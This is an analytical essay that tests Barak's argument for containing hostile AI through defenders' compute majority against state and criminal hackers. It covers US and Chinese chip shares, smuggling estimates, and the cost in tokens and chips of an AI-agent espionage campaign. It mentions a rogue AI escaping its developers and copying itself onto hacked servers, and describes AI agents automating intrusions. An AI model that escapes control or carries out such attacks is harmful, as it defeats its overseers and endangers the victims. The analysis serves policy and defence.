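# State and Criminal Cyber Attackers With AI Compute of Their Own

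## The compute-majority argument and what it assumes about the attacker

States and criminal groups break into computer networks to steal secrets or money and to disrupt services. Both can now use capable large language models to search software for flaws, write code that exploits them and compose messages that deceive a target's staff. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first and to watch networks for intruders. The outcome depends partly on how much computing power each side can put behind its models. Some AI safety researchers conclude from this that people can contain hostile AI as long as most of the world's AI computing power serves responsible actors. They were thinking mainly of an AI system that escapes its makers' control. The question here is whether a majority of computing power also protects against a state that owns data centres, or against a criminal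 economy that earns billions and operates under a government that leaves it alone.

### Compute, inference and open-weight models

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and for a leading model it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. Every answer, line of generated code and step of an automated attack uses inference, which providers measure and price in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. An attacker who obtains a finished model needs compute only for inference.

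People who use a closed model send their requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer or partner can refuse a request, record it or close the account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer has none of these controls.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory, which affects how well they run a large model. A total in H100-equivalents also doesn't show how the owners use the chips.

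### Barak's argument

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, made the argument in two 2025 essays. The earlier one, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, uses North Korea as an example. The country has an estimated arsenal of more than 50 nuclear bombs and probably has chemical and biological weapons. Two hundred years ago, a state with those weapons might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and argues that a hostile superintelligence would be fatal if it were the only one but might be containable if there were many others.

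As a first approximation, he measures intelligence in units of compute, which people can use for attack, defence or neutral, profit-making work. In his account, the present world order holds because more resources go into policing, defence and other ways of keeping the peace than criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states have. AI multiplies what both sides can do with their resources. If defenders keep their lead in intelligence, the old equilibrium should survive, though the size of the lead they need may change.

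The later essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, turns this into two conditions, which together make up the majority argument. It argues that the world can live with some bad AIs if the vast majority of inference compute runs AIs that are faithful and obedient to responsible actors, and if people tilt the balance between offence and defence towards the defender.

The argument therefore includes states from the start, both as its main illustration and in its list of attackers. But Barak's reason for expecting a favourable majority has little bearing on them. He expects obedient AIs to use most of the world's inference compute because customers will want tools that do as they are told. An obedient AI would also do what a hostile intelligence service told it to, and Barak acknowledges that solving the technical problem of obedience does not guarantee that AIs obey good instructions. Commercial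 demand may produce a majority of obedient machines, but whether a majority of their owners are responsible depends on who holds the chips.

### The condition as a formula

Barak's reasoning can take the form of an inequality. Let D be the share of the world's AI compute that defenders hold and d the fraction of it that they use for defence. Let A be the attacker's share and a the fraction that the attacker uses for attack. The defenders are safe if

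D × d > k × A × a

where k is the amount of defensive compute that it takes to offset one unit of offensive compute. If k is 1, the sides trade evenly. Below 1 the defender has the advantage, and above 1 the attacker has it.

The two fractions account for neutral uses of compute. A company that uses a million chips to run chatbots and write marketing copy adds a great deal to D but may add almost nothing to D × d. The earlier essay compares the compute each side uses for defence and attack, as the formula does, but the two conditions in the later essay concern D and k and leave out d.

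The formula also shows when a majority in the ordinary sense, more than half, is enough. If defenders and one attacker hold all the compute between them, the defenders' share must exceed

k × a / (k × a + d)

This threshold is one half when k × a equals d. If a hostile state devotes a large fraction of its compute to attack while defenders devote a small fraction of theirs to defence, the threshold is well above one half even when k is 1, which is why Barak insists on a vast majority.

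No one has measured k for cyber attack in general, and it surely has no single value. Encryption is the defender's best case. Barak points out that a longer key requires slightly more computation from the defender and exponentially more from the attacker, so k is close to zero for breaking a sound cipher. But most intrusions bypass the cipher through a weak point such as a forgotten server or a careless employee. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this a many-to-one problem, because the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker has to find only one.

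Barak put numbers on the ratio only once, in an exchange about biology. In the discussion under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that 50 experts trying to do maximum damage could build mirror bacteria, organisms with reversed molecular structure against which existing life might have little immunity. Barak answered that the intelligence of 5,000 experts preparing for such attacks would have a good chance of stopping the 50. Greenblatt thought the imbalance could be well over a hundredfold. Both men were guessing, and neither figure carries over to software. Still, Barak is optimistic about defence and was willing to assume a hundred defenders for each attacker, so it is unsafe to set k at 1 for convenience.

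Barak also expects k to depend on the size of the attack. He argues that killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones, so the resources an attacker needs should rise faster than the damage. Greenblatt doubted that the record of terrorism shows this, since terrorists may gain less from each further death. Even if Barak is right, this is little reassurance about crime, because an extortion gang makes its money from many separate victims and doesn't need a single enormous success.

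### Four assumptions about the attacker

The majority argument protects against a given attacker only if four things are true:

1. The attacker's share of compute is small.
2. The majority actually uses its compute for defence.
3. Defenders can cut off the attacker's compute.
4. Everyone agrees on who is responsible and who is the attacker.

A lone rogue agent, an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, comes close to meeting all four. It owns no chips, so it has to run on other people's machines. The owners want it gone, and nearly everyone else has a reason to help. Barten and Martin note that when an AI's owner consents to stopping it, the defender also has legal permission to act. No government claims the agent. The fit is still imperfect, because such an agent could copy itself onto hacked servers, and an owner might want it to succeed. A state or a sheltered criminal group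 can fail to meet all four.

Replying to a commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak wrote that defenders can keep hostile AIs at bay if those AIs are "completely dominated". He explained that the ratio should be like that between the nuclear arsenals of the United States and North Korea, not the United States and Russia. This is a demanding standard, and China, which has the most AI compute after the United States, is hard to place on the North Korean side of it. The comparison also sets a low bar for successful defense, because a country can be far too weak for world conquest, as North Korea is, and still have hackers who can rob a bank or shut down a hospital.

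Criminal groups seem to pass this test, since they run no large data centres. But a gang can rent chips when it needs them, or steal access to someone else's if it has no money, so the compute it owns is a poor guide to A.

Most of the majority's chips do ordinary commercial work. Barak recognises that compute for defence has to be set aside deliberately, and he asks that a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute always go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. He does not name the fraction, and nobody is obliged to follow his proposal.

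A deeper doubt is whether defenders would be willing to use their systems aggressively enough. Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs, systems with broadly human-level or greater ability, would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. His reasons include that offence has the advantage, meaning k is high, and that people will not trust even a good AGI with the powers that defence would need. He considers the measures that might work extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, and expects responsible actors to be reluctant to go that far. Their scruples would keep d small even though they are the people who make D large.

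Barak's comparison with policing suggests a reply to Byrnes, although he does not answer him by name. Police forces keep order without matching the ruthlessness of criminals. They have more people and money, they act under law, and much of their work is watching and investigating. Barak also points to the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can mobilise fast and impose harsh measures once they see an emergency.

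This reply works for much of cyber defence. A bank can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software without harming anyone or needing permission, so it has no moral reason to hold back. Byrnes's objection still applies when defence means acting against the attacker's machines. Police can rely on the law because a single government controls the territory. Governments likewise applied the pandemic measures to people within their own jurisdictions, but no such authority exists above two states.

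**Compute that defenders can cut off.** The formula describes a single moment. Defenders need to win only once if they can find a hostile system and switch it off. Otherwise, the inequality has to hold every day for as long as the attacker continues, while the attacker learns from each failure.

Barten and Martin describe the legal forms a defensive AI could take. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few rights outside them. A police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own state's territory. An army or a secret service can reach further, but the other side may treat the operation as an act of war. The attacker ignores all these limits, but lawful defenders have money, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Against a rogue agent on a rented server, these advantages may well outweigh the restrictions.

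Account closures, arrests and hardware seizures are less effective against a state, because the state owns the data centre and makes the local law. A criminal group has some of the same protection if it operates from a safe haven, a territory whose authorities neither arrest nor extradite people who attack foreigners. A cloud company abroad can still close the group's accounts, but local authorities will not arrest the members or seize any chips they own.

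The compute-majority argument assumes agreement about who is responsible. Asked who should hold the compute, Barak replied under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that he hopes for entities "at least somewhat responsive to the will of the people". Many governments that fail this test would still consider themselves responsible. A state that hacks its rivals regards itself as a defender, and many democracies conduct offensive cyber operations.

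Suppose two rival states or blocs each see the other as the attacker, and both devote the same fraction d of their compute to defence and the same fraction a to attack. Under the formula, the bloc with less compute is safe only if the ratio of the larger share to the smaller is below d / (k × a). When defence takes little compute and both sides attack little, that limit is high, so both can be safe and neither needs a majority. When k × a exceeds d, at most one can be safe. Any safety one gains from a majority then comes at the other's expense, which gives each a reason to race for compute.

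### Barak's position in 2026

In July 2026 Barak returned to the subject in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how advanced AI could turn out badly. He keeps the claim about compute but hedges it more. He writes that if intelligence scales with compute, and if good actors' compute dominates that of bad actors, many settings can favour defence, "assuming it is used wisely". That last condition loosely restores the missing fraction d to the argument.

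Barak is now also more specific about k, and judges that cybersecurity probably favours the defender. When code is cheap to write, developers no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and AI agents could give a hospital or a city hall the round-the-clock security staff that it cannot afford today. He allows an exception for the short run, because attackers may adopt new tools earlier than defenders. Dan Lahav builds his case in *The End-State Fallacy* on that exception, arguing that AI is currently scaling offensive capability faster than defensive capacity, whatever the final balance. Lahav runs the AI security company Irregular, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. The two views are compatible, because Barak is describing where k may settle, and an attacker who already has compute can act before it does.

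The same essay gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer who considers using an American AI model for illicit purposes. He might try if the worst outcome were a refusal, but the risk of detection would make him reconsider, because it could expose the whole plan and get him executed. This is a strong argument for monitoring closed models, but it assumes the officer needs an American model. If he has an adequate open-weight model and the chips to run it, he doesn't have to risk detection by an American provider.

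Barak's essay discusses China separately, under geopolitical shifts. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep a qualitative edge over China, rather than contain it as one would a bad actor with a small share of the world's compute. He notes that China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Export controls can give the United States some time, he argues, but the lasting remedy is to build more American and allied capacity in compute, energy and talent. Against China, the attacker with the most compute of its own, the defenders must therefore compete to keep their majority of compute.

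## How AI compute is divided between the United States and China

Barak's argument depends on responsible actors holding the vast majority of the world's AI compute, and China is the rival that could most plausibly hold enough to prevent that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who makes, buys and runs AI chips, has published figures for China's share ranging from about 5% to 15%, which differ mainly in what they count. Together, they suggest that China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly two million H100-equivalents.

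### What each share counts

The lowest figure for China's share comes from counting chips by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Epoch starts with chipmakers' sales and uses company accounts, analysts' research and press reports to work out who bought the chips. Chinese buyers are often easy to identify because some chips, such as Huawei's Ascend and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, go to Chinese customers. According to Epoch's notes on its method, the category covers companies based in China and does not mean that the government owns the chips. The count leaves out smuggled chips.

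About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is located in China and 72% in the United States, according to figures published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its results. Epoch derives these figures, which include the chips China makes itself, from customs records and data on domestic production. A count by owner can give different results, since an American company's data centre in Malaysia is American by owner and Malaysian by location. Customs records may also pick up smuggled chips that the ownership count misses. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

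In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of known large clusters, groups of chips that work together as one machine, and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data for its own charts, advises readers to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. But the data may miss American clusters as well, so China's share could be wrong in either direction. The share is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, another collection of results, estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. At that pace, most of the world's AI compute has been added since May 2025.

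None of these counts attributes compute rented abroad to the Chinese company that rents it. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a count by owner lists them under the cloud company, and a count by location lists them under Malaysia.

| What the figure counts | China | United States | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner | just over 5% | over 70% for the five largest cloud and internet companies | end of 2025 | smuggled chips, rental abroad |
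| Chips by final location | about 10% | 72% | since 2022, published October 2026 | rental abroad |
| Known large clusters | 15% | about 75% | May 2025 | unidentified clusters, rental abroad |
| Chinese rental abroad | no reliable figure | not applicable | not applicable | chips inside China |

Shares from different rows are not comparable because they were calculated by different methods. The change in method explains the apparent fall in China's share from 15% in May 2025 to 5% that December, and the apparent rise to 10% in October 2026. China's official statistics are not directly comparable with these shares either. Hanso (2025) reports a government target of 300 exaflops for 2025, or 300 billion billion operations a second. That target is based on 32-bit arithmetic, whereas H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much faster. Converting the target into a share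 of the world's AI chips would also require knowing which machines it includes.

### How Epoch estimates smuggling

China's total compute depends heavily on how many chips smugglers have brought in. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

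The estimate begins with American indictments and investigative journalism. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. The prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though Epoch interprets other passages of the indictment to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. In the next largest case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equal to about 111,000 H100s. Smaller cases bring the total to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but journalists and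 investigators must also have missed many shipments.

Epoch then builds two models. One counts chips as they leave the legal supply chain. Epoch discounts each case for the chance that the chips went elsewhere, and discounts all cases for false or exaggerated reports. It then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The model's median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

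The other model is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can advertise them. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplies a plausible number of sellers (38 to 150 for that year) by a plausible volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. This model's median estimate is about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

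Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so both models should give the same number. Epoch averages them, with more weight on the diversion model, and gets a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is close to the higher of the two results because both distributions have long upper tails, which raise the median when draws are averaged. Averaging also narrows the range, which would be justified if the two models' errors were independent. But both models use some of the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

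Other estimates are similar. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling was already large enough to undermine the controls significantly. But Zakaria started from the center's estimate for 2024, and Epoch took much of its market model from the same work. Because the three estimates share a method, their agreement is weak confirmation. The mismatch in Malaysian trade is better evidence because it comes from different data, although it covers only one route.

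### About two million H100-equivalents

The public smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that the latter is about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling brings China's total to nearly 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled.

Google holds about five million H100-equivalents, which Epoch puts at roughly 25% of the world's AI compute, so the world total was about 20 million at the end of 2025. China's 1.9 million is a little over 9% of that, close to the 10% in the count by location. This is a useful check on that count but not an independent one, because Epoch produced both numbers. They also cover slightly different periods. China's share would be about 7% if smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch's range and about 14% if it was at the top, in which case more than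 half of China's compute would be smuggled.

On these figures, China has a minority of AI compute, roughly two million H100-equivalents, which is not much for a country of its size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone uses about 1.7 million, based on the electric power that OpenAI says its data centres have. But Chinese companies own China's chips, so no foreign provider can cut them off by closing an account, and they keep most of the chips in China, where foreign courts cannot order them seized.

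Most of China's AI compute is presumably used for commercial work, as in the United States. But the Chinese government could use some of it without owning the chips. It already decides which foreign chips Chinese companies may import, and it could order those companies to give computing time to its intelligence services.

The American share of AI compute, 72%, is about seven times China's 10%. By the formula given earlier, if the United States were the only defender and a unit of compute were worth as much in attack as in defence, China could match American defence only by devoting about seven times as large a fraction of its compute to attack. That margin is comfortable if the United States devotes 10% of its compute to defence, because China would need about 70%, but thin if it devotes 1%, because China would need only about 7%. The ratio is also far short of the domination that Barak asked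 for, which he likened to the American nuclear lead over North Korea.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, and until November 2026 American law generally allowed this. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

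The US Commerce Department released a new rule on 16 November, described in the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that report their imports.

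Nobody has published a reliable figure for the compute involved, and the department gave none, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best clue is a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion corresponded to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $44 billion would buy about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than China's domestic stock at the end of 2025. This conversion is crude, and some of the lost sales may have nothing to do with Chinese tenants, but it suggests that rental is too large to ignore.

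Rented chips add to China's computing power, but outsiders can switch them off, because the owner can cancel the contract and the host country can order it to. If the new rule works, China will have less compute, but its companies will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, which nobody abroad can disconnect. Something similar happened in 2025. Washington began to require a licence for the H20 in April, and by July smugglers had moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to the *Financial Times*. The effect this time depends partly on whether the rule survives. WilmerHale notes that the department had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act without one.

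### Licensed sales and Beijing's import limits

The US government had meanwhile loosened its controls on direct sales. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

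By July the United States had licensed more buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips in China, but deliveries were still negligible, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

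China's own policy explains much of the shortfall. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips and has withheld approval for large imports of the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If Beijing admitted them, China would have almost a third more compute than it had at the end of 2025.

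Both governments' policies remained unsettled in late November. The new rental rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes a suspended Chinese ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which China could use to apply pressure. Washington has never approved sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. But HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested in an interview that week that he could allow them in two or three years.

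### Why the gap will probably widen

If China cannot import enough AI chips, it has to make them, and its leading designer is Huawei. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range. If Huawei's chips were the only ones added in China and Nvidia's the only ones added elsewhere, China's share of the world's AI compute would fall from about 9% to about 6% in one year. Imports and other Chinese chipmakers will make the fall smaller, while Google's and Amazon's own chips will make it larger.

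Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce it in quantity, and Epoch expects them to supply enough for 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory. Most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

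Chinese processors also lag behind Nvidia's. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so its factories fit about half as many transistors into the same area as the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful current chip has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

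Individual data centres show the same gap. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, and projects about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than double the August 2026 figure. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI has measured since August 2024, it would grow about sixfold over the same eighteen months. Very large sites matter most for training leading models, while an attacker who only needs to run finished models can spread the work over many smaller sites.

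### How the gap could narrow

Chinese memory production is growing fast. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to about 11 by 2028. This does not close the gap in compute, because Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic with each unit of memory by then. But arithmetic may be the wrong measure for inference, because a chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and memory speed often limits how fast it can run. The better version of Huawei's current chip, due at the end of 2026, has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100 despite its slower arithmetic. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese-made memory rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Nvidia is still far ahead, but a count in H100-equivalents understates what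 Huawei's chips can contribute to running a model.

Huawei's software tools are now less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips deliver less of their rated speed. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. This may change, because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to find and fix the problems in Huawei's software.

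Changes in trade policy could shift the balance faster than advances in chipmaking. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would provide more computing power than China's own chipmakers could produce before 2028 or 2029. Nothing close to that number has arrived, but the calculation shows how much of the American lead depends on whether a US president licenses exports and Beijing allows them in.

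The gap in shares is still more likely to widen than not, at least until 2028. For the years after that, Epoch considers an optimistic case in which China expands memory production about eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But Huawei's 2030 output alone would be at least six times China's total stock at the end of 2025, so the compute available to the Chinese government could grow several times over even as the country's share of the world total falls.

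## How much compute an attack uses and how much a defender can bring to bear

How useful two million H100-equivalents are to China's hackers depends on how much compute an attack takes. By a rough calculation, about a dozen H100s could have run the part of an October 2026 espionage campaign that analysts can count, so a country's share of the world's compute hardly matters for attacks of this kind. It probably matters more for harder work, such as searching software for unknown flaws.

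### The Vapor Panda campaign

Since 2021 the American security company CrowdStrike has tracked a China-linked espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda. On 17 October 2026 the group began using ARTEX, an agent framework (software that gives a language model tools, memory and a division of tasks so that it can carry out long jobs). Over the next 11 days the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*.

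A programmer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July for authorised security tests. The programmer withdrew the code in October because of its misuse, but copies still circulate, iTnews reported. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect one they choose. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A main agent handed work to planner and worker agents, which kept a shared record of their findings. A human operator chose the targets and wrote instructions in Chinese at decision points.

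The targets included foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. The group also broke into telecoms companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

The number of attacks that succeeded is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140, or roughly 70% of the targets, but that figure includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence. Nine is best read as a minimum, because CrowdStrike sees most where customers run its software, and the operator at one point told the agents to look for machines without it. The higher figure may be right, but the evidence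 for it is weaker, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. ARTEX works partly by trial and error and many of its commands fail, so the campaign did not advance 40 times as fast. The larger gain was that one operator could pursue many targets at once.

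Other attackers have also used ARTEX. Microsoft found that another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, used it to compromise a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that, according to the FBI, this gave the group access to more than 2,250 customer systems, and attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the data of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China who wanted money probably carried out the Korean attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console, though about 650 of them were in two blocks of identical hosting.

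None of this shows that AI can replace hackers. Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher who studied other ARTEX cases, told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a separate campaign in which the attackers broke into a network by hand and brought in an AI agent about two weeks later. The agent then needed three to four days to help them take over the network's main administrator accounts.

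### The cost in dollars

CrowdStrike says that ARTEX's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens (the text that a model reads) in a single intrusion. Agents read far more than they write because they reread their instructions and earlier results at each step. OhmyNews' *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시*, a Korean article on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, says that input is often several hundred times as large as output.

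V4.1 Flash is a reasonable guess for the model that Vapor Panda used. The attacker in the South Korean case ran ARTEX mainly on V4.1 Flash, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the ARTEX servers that attackers control.

DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens of new input outside peak hours, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The planning agents' input would therefore have cost

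1,400 × $0.15 = $210

if all of it was new. But DeepSeek charges only $0.003 per million tokens for repeated input, because its servers store the results of text they have recently processed and don't have to do the work again. If nine-tenths of the input was repeated, the bill falls to

(140 × $0.15) + (1,260 × $0.003) ≈ $25

Output costs $0.60 per million tokens. One token of output for every hundred of input would add about $8.

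Peak prices are double. The peak hours listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* in September fell on weekday mornings and afternoons in Beijing, so an operator who kept office hours there could have paid up to $420 for the input. Resale prices also change a lot. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, new input for V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 on 26 November but had cost as little as $0.02 earlier that month, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

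A second set of data supports these figures. Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten ARTEX servers with open databases, which let it read the operators' instructions and the agents' work. One operator spent about two weeks attacking ten unofficial app-signing services to steal the certificates that let software run on iPhones. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, which Check Point priced at $700 to $1,500, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). That is two to four cents per million tokens, a rate low enough to suggest that most of the input in such attacks is repeated. At that rate, 1.4 billion tokens would cost between $27 and $58.

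### The cost in chips

A price can hide a subsidy, so it is worth estimating the hardware separately. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that it uses for that token. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but activates only 8 billion of them when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. For the planning agents' input this gives

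2 × 8 billion × 1.4 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At a fifth of that speed (20% utilisation), one H100 would need about 56,000 seconds, or 16 hours.

Other plausible assumptions give similar answers. Halving the utilisation doubles the time to 31 hours. An older version, V4 Flash, would take about 25 hours, as it activates 13 billion parameters for each token, according to the AI provider Doubleword. The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out work that grows with the length of the text the model is handling. Even after a million tokens of text, V4.1 Flash uses a total of 20 to 30 billion operations per token written, according to a DeepSeek chart in OhmyNews. At 30 billion for every token, the intrusion would take 29 hours. Reusing stored results would cut all these times sharply.

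The next step is to assume that every one of 200 targets cost as much as this intrusion.

| | One intrusion | 200 intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1.4 billion | 280 billion |
| Off-peak price, all input new | $210 | $42,000 |
| Off-peak price, nine-tenths repeated | $25 | $5,000 |
| H100-hours, all input new | 16 | 3,100 |
| H100s needed for 11 days | less than 0.1 | 12 |

Twelve H100s could have done the planning agents' reading for the whole campaign, and China's total stock of chips could do it in about six seconds. Even on the lower count of nine successes, the cost is less than $5,000 per organisation penetrated.

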